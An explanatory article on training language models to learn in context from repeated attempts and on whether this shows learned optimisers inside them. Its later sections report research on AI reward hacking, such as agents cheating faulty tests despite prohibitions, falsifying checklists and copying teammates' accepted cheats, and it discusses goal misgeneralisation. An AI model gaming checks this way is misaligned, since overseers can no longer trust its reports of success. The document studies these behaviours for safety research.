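Developers disclose little about whether they train models on repeated attempts within one context. The technical report on Kimi k1.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is a partial exception. According to *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Moonshot rewarded only the final outcome instead of estimating the value of each step, and observed that the model learned to try different lines of reasoning and recover from its mistakes. But this trial and error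 happens inside a single answer, where the model checks its own work and gets no reward between attempts. Google DeepMind researchers have trained Gemini and Gemma models on bandit problems, but those experiments don't show how Google trained the released versions.

Academic groups have published more. They usually start from models that already have some post-training, such as Llama 3.1 Instruct or Qwen3, so their results show what further training adds.

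### Imitating a bandit algorithm

In *EVOLvE*, Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) applied algorithm distillation to Gemini 1.5 Flash. They ran UCB on bandits described in words, with videos or clothes as the arms, and fine-tuned the model to predict UCB's choices from the history written out as text. The loss has the same form as Laskin and colleagues', but Gemini had already been pretrained on text.

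Nie and colleagues compared 32 combinations of model and method on 16 kinds of bandit. A method's win rate is the share of comparisons in which it earned significantly more reward than its rival.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, raw history | 27.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, summary | 34.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, five UCB runs in the prompt | 50.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, summary | 60.0% |
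| Gemini 1.5 Flash, fine-tuned on UCB, raw history | 65.6% |
| UCB | 90.6% |

The fine-tuned model outperformed the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and no longer needed a summary. Its win rate was only 28.3% when Nie and colleagues condensed the histories in both training and testing. Training on easy bandits with five arms also helped on hard ones with 20, where the fine-tuned model's win rate was 48.4%, compared with 34.0% for the original model with a summary. This result doesn't show transfer to other kinds of task.

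On a film recommendation task, the fine-tuned model's win rate rose from 28.6% to 89.3% when the text included UCB's reward estimate and exploration bonus for each film. This is weaker evidence of in-context reinforcement learning than it seems, because the model then only had to add the two numbers for each film and pick the film with the highest total.

*When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that language models trained on bandits, by imitating experts or by reinforcement learning, performed about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling, even in runs six times longer than those in training. But they were more likely than the original models to stop exploring early and fail badly, a problem that average regret can hide. One possible reason is that most of an expert's choices are greedy, so a model can predict nearly all of them without learning when to explore.

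### Learning from the model's own better attempts

For most tasks, no algorithm like UCB exists to imitate. Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, used the model's own successes instead. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct attempted tasks from ten groups, including twenty questions, Wordle, Battleship and customer service. It usually made 20 attempts per task, with extra randomness so that the attempts differed. Tajwar and colleagues fine-tuned the model on good attempts and then on pairs of a better and a worse attempt. The main part of the loss for a pair is

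−log σ(β(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

where Δ₊ and Δ₋ are the amounts by which training has raised the log-probability of the model's actions in the better and the worse attempt, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better attempt becomes more likely relative to the worse one.

Training on about 22,500 attempts raised the average success rate over the ten groups by 47% of its original value. To test transfer, Tajwar and colleagues left one group out of training at a time. In the bandit group, the model tries arms 20 times and then has to name the best one. The success rate on bandits rose from 42.25% to 62.25% without any bandits in training, though the test set contained only one bandit task. The success rate on Mastermind, in which the player must deduce a hidden code, barely improved.

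Each of these attempts is a single episode. The training teaches the model to gather information before it commits to an answer, but does not require it to use information from a failed episode in the next one.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied how Gemma 2 models fail at bandit problems, then trained them. With ten arms and 50 choices, the models with 9 and 27 billion parameters tried only about 6.5 arms on average, even when they reasoned first. When one action filled the context, the 2-billion-parameter model chose that action 96% of the time, whatever its reward, while the largest model did so 14% of the time. The models' written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but 64% of the choices that followed correct reasoning were greedy. Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning lowered regret and increased exploration, though exploration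 still fell short of the best strategy's.

### Credit for a failed first attempt

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, applied the idea behind RL² to a language model. Their method, LaMer, trains the model on trials of up to three linked episodes:

1. The model attempts a task. If it succeeds, the trial ends.
2. If it fails, it writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt.
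3. It starts again from the same initial state, with the earlier attempt and the reflection in its context.
4. After the trial, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights. The reward is 10 for a success and 0 otherwise.

The objective is

J(θ) = E[g₁ + γ_traj·g₂ + γ_traj²·g₃]

where gₙ is the discounted reward from episode n and γ_traj is a second discount factor, applied between episodes. Jiang and colleagues usually set it to 0.6. If the model fails at first and succeeds on its second attempt, the actions in the first episode therefore receive a credit of about 6. In ordinary reinforcement learning they would receive nothing. The reflection also earns credit for what follows it, so the model learns to write useful ones.

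Suppose a trial has two episodes, and the model can begin in one of two ways. A safe strategy succeeds 30% of the time and teaches nothing when it fails, so the second attempt also has a 30% chance. An exploratory strategy succeeds only 10% of the time, but a failure reveals enough to raise the chance on the second attempt to 80%. Ignoring the discount within episodes, the expected returns are

safe: 3 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 3 = 4.26

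exploratory: 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 8 = 5.32

Training on single episodes favours the safe strategy, by 3 to 1. LaMer favours exploration, as it would for any γ_traj above about 0.39.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in this way on three tasks. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. In MineSweeper, the player opens safe squares and avoids hidden mines, and in Webshop, it has to find and buy a product that fits a description. The comparison model came from the best of four ordinary reinforcement learning methods and used the same number of episodes per update. These are the success rates:

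| | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, first attempt | 41.6% | 52.0% | 73.4% |
| LaMer, first attempt | 42.4% | 44.1% | 67.8% |
| Ordinary training, within three attempts | 44.1% | 55.1% | 75.2% |
| Ordinary training, within three attempts, with memory | 47.9% | 60.4% | 74.0% |
| LaMer, within three attempts | 55.9% | 74.4% | 89.1% |

Within three attempts, LaMer beats the ordinary model by about 12 percentage points on Sokoban, 19 on MineSweeper and 14 on Webshop. (The paper's abstract gives 11, 14 and 19, which swaps the last two tasks.) This comparison favours LaMer because the ordinary model could not see its earlier attempts. When the ordinary model has the same memory of attempts and reflections, it trails by 8, 14 and 15 points.

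On MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer does worse on the first attempt and much better later, as expected of a model that gives up some early reward for information. The player can see the whole board in Sokoban, so the gain there must come from correcting mistakes and planning better.

The reflections matter a lot. When Jiang and colleagues trained the model with only the raw attempts in context, its success rate on Sokoban fell to 34.8%, below that of ordinary training. With only the reflections, it did slightly better on all three tasks than with both. Kwon and colleagues similarly found that written notes made a model less likely to copy its old attempts.

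LaMer clearly produces in-context reinforcement learning in the weak sense, but the results don't establish that it does so in the strong sense. A trial ends at the first success, so every completed attempt in the context is a failure with the same final reward. The model learns from the details of each failure, such as where a mine was, and never has to prefer a high-scoring attempt to a low-scoring one.

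### Harder tasks and unfamiliar games

With more boxes in Sokoban or more mines in MineSweeper, both kinds of model did worse, but LaMer still led by about 10 points in the hardest version of Sokoban and 5 in the hardest version of MineSweeper. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, Jiang and colleagues trained models on four types of chore and tested them on two others. LaMer succeeded at cooling an object 81.0% of the time, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training, and at placing two objects 50.2% of the time, compared with 36.0%. The test chores were new, but the rooms and commands were familiar, and one of the training chores was heating an object, which is much like cooling one.

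*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* tests transfer between different games. Its method, ORBIT, trains Qwen3 models on five games, including Wordle, Minesweeper and Blackjack, with three episodes per task. The reward is the number of successes, and no instruction asks for reflection. On games absent from training, the 8-billion-parameter model had these success rates in the third episode:

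| | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22% | 27% |
| Trained on single episodes | 45% | 21% |
| Trained with ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

In Maze, training on single episodes accounts for most of the improvement and most of the extra exploration. After a failed first episode, the starting model visited 1.6 new squares in the second, the model trained on single episodes visited 4.1, and the ORBIT model visited 4.7. Mastermind is better evidence that training on linked episodes helps, because training on single episodes made third-episode performance worse. But Mastermind resembles Wordle, where the player also works out a hidden sequence from feedback on guesses.

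Mittal, Castellani and colleagues (2026), in *LatentGym*, found much less transfer. They gave Qwen3-8B sequences of ten tasks that shared a hidden pattern. In one game, the model had to guess a number between 1 and 1,000, but the answer always came from the same small set. Total reward in this game was 5.78 after training on whole sequences, compared with 3.36 after training on single tasks and 2.23 for the starting model. When they trained the model on three games and tested it on a fourth, its total reward was on average only 14% higher than the starting model's. They did not compare this with single-task training on the same three games, so part of the 14% may come from the model playing better in general.

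Mittal and colleagues also tested exploration and exploitation separately. In the number game, one model played the first few tasks and another took over with the full history. Replacing a first player trained on single tasks with one trained on sequences raised the later reward by 0.7 to 17.4%, while the same change to the second player raised it by 13.0 to 30.1%. In this game, the training mainly taught the model to use information it already had, but the balance between exploration and exploitation differed in other games.

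*MAGE* (2026) trains a model over several episodes against the same opponent and rewards it for the result of the last one. Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026), in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, train one model to write advice for another, and this advice helped on most types of task absent from training. *Meta-TTL* (2026) optimises the instructions for writing such advice. Success with the last two methods is weaker evidence that the acting model can learn from rewards, because another model reads the history for it.

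### Training on values and on regret

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to estimate the value of each action by Q-learning, using the whole history instead of only the current state. The task was Frozen Lake, a grid with a goal and several holes that the model can't see in advance. The data came from ordinary reinforcement learning on 250 maps, with the episodes for each map in random order. Unlike in algorithm distillation, the order doesn't matter, because the rewards supply the learning signal.

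On new maps, the model's success rate rose from 10% in early episodes to 90% by the 30th. But the evaluation forced random actions at first and phased them out over 20 episodes, so success would have risen even if the model had learned nothing from its context. Without forced exploration, the model settled into poor routes or walked in loops. In a better test, the model got two recorded paths that crossed, only one of which led to the goal. It had to start on one and switch to the other, and it did so on all ten maps. Rentschler and Roberts report no results for Llama before this training, so we don't know how much the training contributed.

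Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, proposed training directly on regret. In their setting, each action has a loss in every round, and the model learns the losses of all the actions after it chooses. The ideal objective is the regret on the worst possible sequence of losses:

L(θ) = max over ℓ₁, …, ℓ_T of Regret(θ; ℓ₁, …, ℓ_T)

Nobody can check every sequence, so the training loss is computed on several drawn at random, and those with higher regret count more. This needs no labels for the best action. For a single layer of linear attention, the weights that minimise a simple version of this training loss provably carry out follow-the-regularised-leader, a known algorithm that favours the actions with the lowest total loss so far, with a penalty that prevents extreme choices.

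Transformers trained this way kept their regret low on sequences where GPT-4's regret seemed to keep growing. But they were small and not pretrained as language models, and they had no need to explore because they received the loss of every action. A later method by Park and others (2025) fine-tunes language models on their own low-regret runs, and was tested mostly on bandits.

### A new ability or an existing one

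Reinforcement learning can turn a network with random weights into an in-context learner, as it did with RL². In *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and colleagues list several transformers that later work trained in a similar way. Language models are already pretrained, and several results suggest that further training draws on abilities they already have. Five examples in the prompt gave Gemini 1.5 Flash a large part of the benefit of fine-tuning. Gemma 2 often reasoned correctly but then chose badly. Tajwar and colleagues say their method needs a starting model that already succeeds sometimes, because the model learns only from its own attempts.

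LaMer's training seems to strengthen a weak ability to use past attempts in some tasks, and in others it may create one. Before any training, asking Qwen3-4B to reflect on its failures did not help on Sokoban. It solved 12.1% of puzzles within three attempts, compared with 12.9% without reflection. After ordinary training, memory and reflections added 4 points on Sokoban and 5 on MineSweeper, so the model already had a modest ability to use past attempts. LaMer added another 8 and 14 points. On Webshop, memory did not help the ordinary model. Transfer to unfamiliar games is still too limited to call the result a general learning algorithm.

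Running the same training from random weights would be the obvious control, but it can't work for LaMer. A network with random weights would produce meaningless text, almost never complete a task and so receive no useful reward. Nie and colleagues' method doesn't have this problem, because UCB supplies the right choices. Researchers could train three copies of one architecture on the same written UCB histories, increasing the number of histories step by step:

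- a base language model
- a network with random weights
- a network with random weights that has first learned to read such records and report each arm's count and average reward

If the second copy matched the first with the same number of histories, pretraining would have contributed little. If only the third copy matched the first, pretraining would mainly have taught the language model to read the records. If the first copy outperformed both others on new kinds of bandit, pretraining would probably have taught it something about how to explore.

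Experimenters could test whether a model trained with LaMer learns from its failed attempts, and they would not need to do any new training. Before the second attempt, they could replace the model's failed attempt and reflection with those from a different puzzle. If the success rate stayed the same, the training would have taught the model to play better on a second try without learning from the first.

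## Is a meta-trained reinforcement learner evidence of learned optimisers in language models?

Researchers who train a network on learning histories or linked episodes want it to learn in context. A network might also acquire this ability without anyone intending it, and use it to pursue an aim nobody chose. In 2022, some readers took algorithm distillation as a sign that language models could contain a learned optimiser of this unintended kind.

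### What a learned optimiser is

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A learned optimiser, or mesa-optimiser, is a trained network that does this. Training has a base objective, such as accurate prediction or high reward. The objective inside the network is called the mesa-objective, and no programmer specifies it.

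An agent's learned goal can differ from the goal it was rewarded for without anyone noticing during training. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks red objects does just as well as one that seeks doors. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the agent that seeks red objects would navigate skilfully to the furniture instead of the doors.

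The definition concerns the algorithm inside a system, so behaviour alone cannot settle whether it applies. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. It helps to separate three properties that people often run together:

- **Running a learning procedure.** The transformers that learned temporal difference updates do this, but they only estimate values and never choose an action.
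- **Searching for actions that serve an objective.** A chess program does this when it compares moves by their predicted results, even if it learns nothing from one game to the next.
- **Having an objective that differs from the training objective.** *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrates agents that stay capable in new situations but pursue the wrong goal. This evidence comes from behaviour, so it does not show whether the agents search.

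Some authors use the term more loosely. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) applies it to in-context gradient descent, which searches over the parameters of a small predictive model rather than over actions.

### The argument from algorithm distillation

Hubinger and colleagues thought the 2016 work on meta-trained networks came closer than any other existing research to producing learned optimisers. The 2020 LessWrong post *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* brought similar networks to wider attention. Botvinick, then head of neuroscience research at DeepMind, had described a second learning algorithm emerging inside a recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning. One commenter took this as evidence that learned optimisers are likely and hard to avoid.

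Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the result followed from basic theory. Training for reward on bandits favours a network that uses its history, whether or not it contains any search. Another commenter answered a similar objection by citing research in which such networks track the statistics a Bayesian would need. Tracking those statistics is more than repeating the last action that won, but it is not search either.

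Those networks were trained for reward over many attempts, which does not happen in ordinary pretraining. Algorithm distillation seemed to remove this difference, because it trains networks only by prediction.

1. After algorithm distillation, a transformer can learn new tasks from rewards.
2. A network trained by prediction can therefore contain a reinforcement learner.
3. Language models also train by prediction, on text by people who learn and plan.
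4. A language model may therefore contain a reinforcement learner, possibly with an objective of its own.

*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper* opens by recalling the reaction that the result looked like "strong evidence of a mesa-optimizer in the wild". Its author then argues that returning to the last rewarded square would explain the results in Dark Room. Even if the transformer had learned something more general, we could infer little about language models from algorithm distillation. Other readers on LessWrong pointed out that Laskin and colleagues trained their model to imitate learners. Its success is therefore weak evidence that a learner would appear when nobody selects the data for that purpose.

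The size of the update depends on how surprising the result was. Suppose algorithm distillation had a 95% chance of working if training on text often produces reinforcement learners, and a 90% chance if it rarely does. Its success then multiplies the odds of "often" by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. The post's author would have strongly expected the experiments to turn out as they did, and so barely changed their mind. Someone who doubted that training on prediction could produce a learner at all should have updated more.

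The author also doubted that in-context reinforcement learning would ever matter much, because a model can learn only from what fits in its context. This objection is somewhat weaker now that context windows hold hundreds of thousands of tokens and models can carry notes from one attempt to the next.

### Why training on text might still produce search

A better case for learned optimisers in language models does not rely on algorithm distillation. Hubinger and colleagues argue that varied tasks favour them, because training cannot prepare a separate rule for every situation. In their simple model, the total optimisation available in each situation is

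(P − f(x))/N + x

P is the optimisation that training can supply, x is the amount the network does itself when it runs, f(x) is the amount of P used to build that ability, and N is the number of situations that each need a different policy. Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is 10x. With 5 situations, ready-made rules (x = 0) give a total of 200 per situation, while a network with x = 100 gives 100. With 100 situations, ready-made rules give 10, while the network with x = 100 still gives 100.

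Natural text is extremely varied, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still lists next-word prediction among the kinds of training that could produce a learned optimiser. But the model assumes that every situation needs a completely different policy, whereas documents share grammar, facts and patterns of reasoning, so one learned rule can help with millions of them.

Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that predicting people may require a process much like human judgment. For example, working out good moves helps in predicting a chess commentary. This is a reason to expect some search in a language model, but a weaker reason to expect a lasting objective. A model predicting a novel about a thief and a detective has to predict the plans of both, and their aims conflict, so any search it does would be for ways to achieve the aims of whichever character it is predicting.

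However, a transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to produce each token, and Hubinger and colleagues expect limits on computation time to favour ready-made rules over search. Written reasoning loosens this limit. A model that writes down three plans, predicts the outcome of each and picks the best is searching in the ordinary sense. But the objective then usually comes from the prompt, and most models that reason this way have had reinforcement learning after pretraining.

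### Why improvement over episodes is not enough

Rising rewards show at most that a network runs some learning procedure. Fang and Rajan's transformers found rewards in new mazes by computing an angle or following tags, and there was no sign that they compared complete plans. Wu and colleagues could read a table of action values from a transformer trained to imitate Q-learning. That is closer to a learned optimiser, but they did not show that the network used the table to choose actions.

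Whether the transformer has learned a separate objective is a subtler question. Algorithm distillation trains it to predict the source algorithm's actions, whereas a reinforcement learner inside it would aim for reward. Both objectives lead to the same behaviour as long as the source algorithm keeps improving. When the source algorithm stalls, a good predictor would stall too, but a reinforcement learner would try to do better.

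The evidence is mixed. Transformers trained on slow algorithms reproduce some of those algorithms' poor behaviour, as a predictor would. Zisman and colleagues' transformers outperformed the best policy in their artificial histories, as a reward seeker would, but part of that gain may come from choosing the most common action on each square. A sharper test would use histories in which the source algorithm reliably settles on the same poor route, so that the most common action is the wrong one.

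### Reward hacking that grows through feedback

Language models provide more direct evidence when feedback in the context leads them to reward hack, which means raising a score by exploiting flaws in how it is computed instead of doing the intended task. This resembles what people fear from a learned optimiser, because the model seems to pursue the score against the wishes of whoever set the task.

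In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) built text games with planted shortcuts, so that a program could detect every hack. In one experiment, models played ten word-guessing games in a row, with a memory of the earlier ones. Three models often needed several games before they first used the shortcut, and after that they almost always used it again. Two others never used it. The three models' behaviour changed while their weights stayed fixed, but once a model has found where the answer is, repeating what worked is enough to explain why it keeps using the shortcut.

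Feedback can also help a model discover a hack it would otherwise miss. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) showed models their reward after each failed attempt and told them to reflect on how to improve. On a task where success required falsifying a checklist, GPT-4o mini never cheated in 10,000 independent attempts but did so in 2% of runs with feedback. The highest unaided rate consistent with those 10,000 attempts is about 0.03%. Below that rate, it would take more than 60 independent attempts to reach a 2% chance of cheating at least once. Stronger models cheated in up to 97% of runs.

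Extra attempts alone therefore don't explain the increase. But the runs with feedback added the reward, the earlier attempts and the instruction to reflect all at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The prompt also already gives the model the objective of improving its score, and the tasks offered no honest way to score high, so a model that tries to follow the instruction will be drawn towards cheating.

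In the experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents wrote programs for problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions explicitly forbade the cheat. When the agents' shared record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. In experiments that changed only the cheat's label, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. The label mattered more here than scores did in Kwon and colleagues' programming experiments, perhaps because agents could learn from the label, but not from the code, what the grader would allow.

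Vaid proposes two explanations that don't need a learned optimiser, which are that the label may act as permission and that the record may supply a method. Merely telling lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty record and weren't told this. This supports the permission explanation, though an agent that pursued acceptance for its own sake might respond the same way. But such an agent should avoid methods that fail to win acceptance, and 59 of 172 agents cheated after an AI reviewer had judged a teammate's cheat, which the reviewer rejected in all but one case. This result fits copying a method better than pursuing acceptance.

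The cheating also carried over to new problems. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again when the next problem came with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. This was more than literal copying, because they could not reuse the old code. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect therefore seems to depend on the earlier conversation, which still contained the accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so models also differ in how they respond to such a record.

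Some of what researchers call reward hacking is even simpler, because a model can do it just by following bad feedback. *COBALT* (2026) describes models that change correct programs to satisfy incorrect tests. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) uses one model as both writer and judge, and counts it as reward hacking when the judge's scores diverge from those of human readers.

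### Pretraining or later reinforcement learning

All the tests of feedback above used post-trained models, and reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit a score. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures how often agents with access to files and tools exploit weaknesses in the scoring of their work. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a related model trained with reinforcement learning. This is only one pair of models, but the difference suggests that the exploits come from later training and not from text alone.

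*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measured a model's readiness to exploit a flawed reward as training continued. When the experimenters blocked two of three kinds of exploit without telling the model, it concentrated on the third. Training on the correct reward suppressed the cheating but not the readiness to cheat. Under random rewards, the measure of readiness fell from 0.74 back towards the honest baseline of about 0.15. The behaviour looks more like a general tendency than a memorised trick. However, the model adapted through weight updates, so the results do not show that it contains a learner of its own.

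### What would change each side's mind

People who expect learned optimisers in language models can point to the variety of text, the need to predict people who plan, and models that keep cheating when explicitly told not to. They need algorithm distillation only to show that prediction can produce a learner, so the analogy doesn't have to be perfect. Sceptics can reply that every finding so far can be explained more simply by copying, permission, instructions in the prompt or later reinforcement learning, and that behaviour can't show that a model is searching in any case.

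The most persuasive evidence for sceptics would come from inside a base model. Researchers would have to find representations of several possible actions, their predicted results and a score that ranks them. They would then have to show that changing the score changes the model's choice in the predicted direction across unrelated tasks. To show that the model also has an objective separate from the prompt's, they would have to find that the same score still guides its choices when the prompt sets a different goal.

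A behavioural experiment could first rule out some explanations. Experimenters could let a model find an exploit through feedback, then stop rewarding it and reward a different one without telling the model, all within one context. A model that copies past successes should keep using the old exploit for a while. A model that switches quickly, without seeing an example of the new exploit, must be doing something more flexible, though it could still be following an instruction to score well. Experimenters could test this by removing that instruction and forbidding exploits.

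The case that text alone produces learned optimisers would be much weaker if, in the same experiment, base models of every size ignored the change and only models later trained with reinforcement learning adapted to it. It would weaken further if researchers traced the path from feedback to choice in those base models and found only retrieval of earlier attempts.
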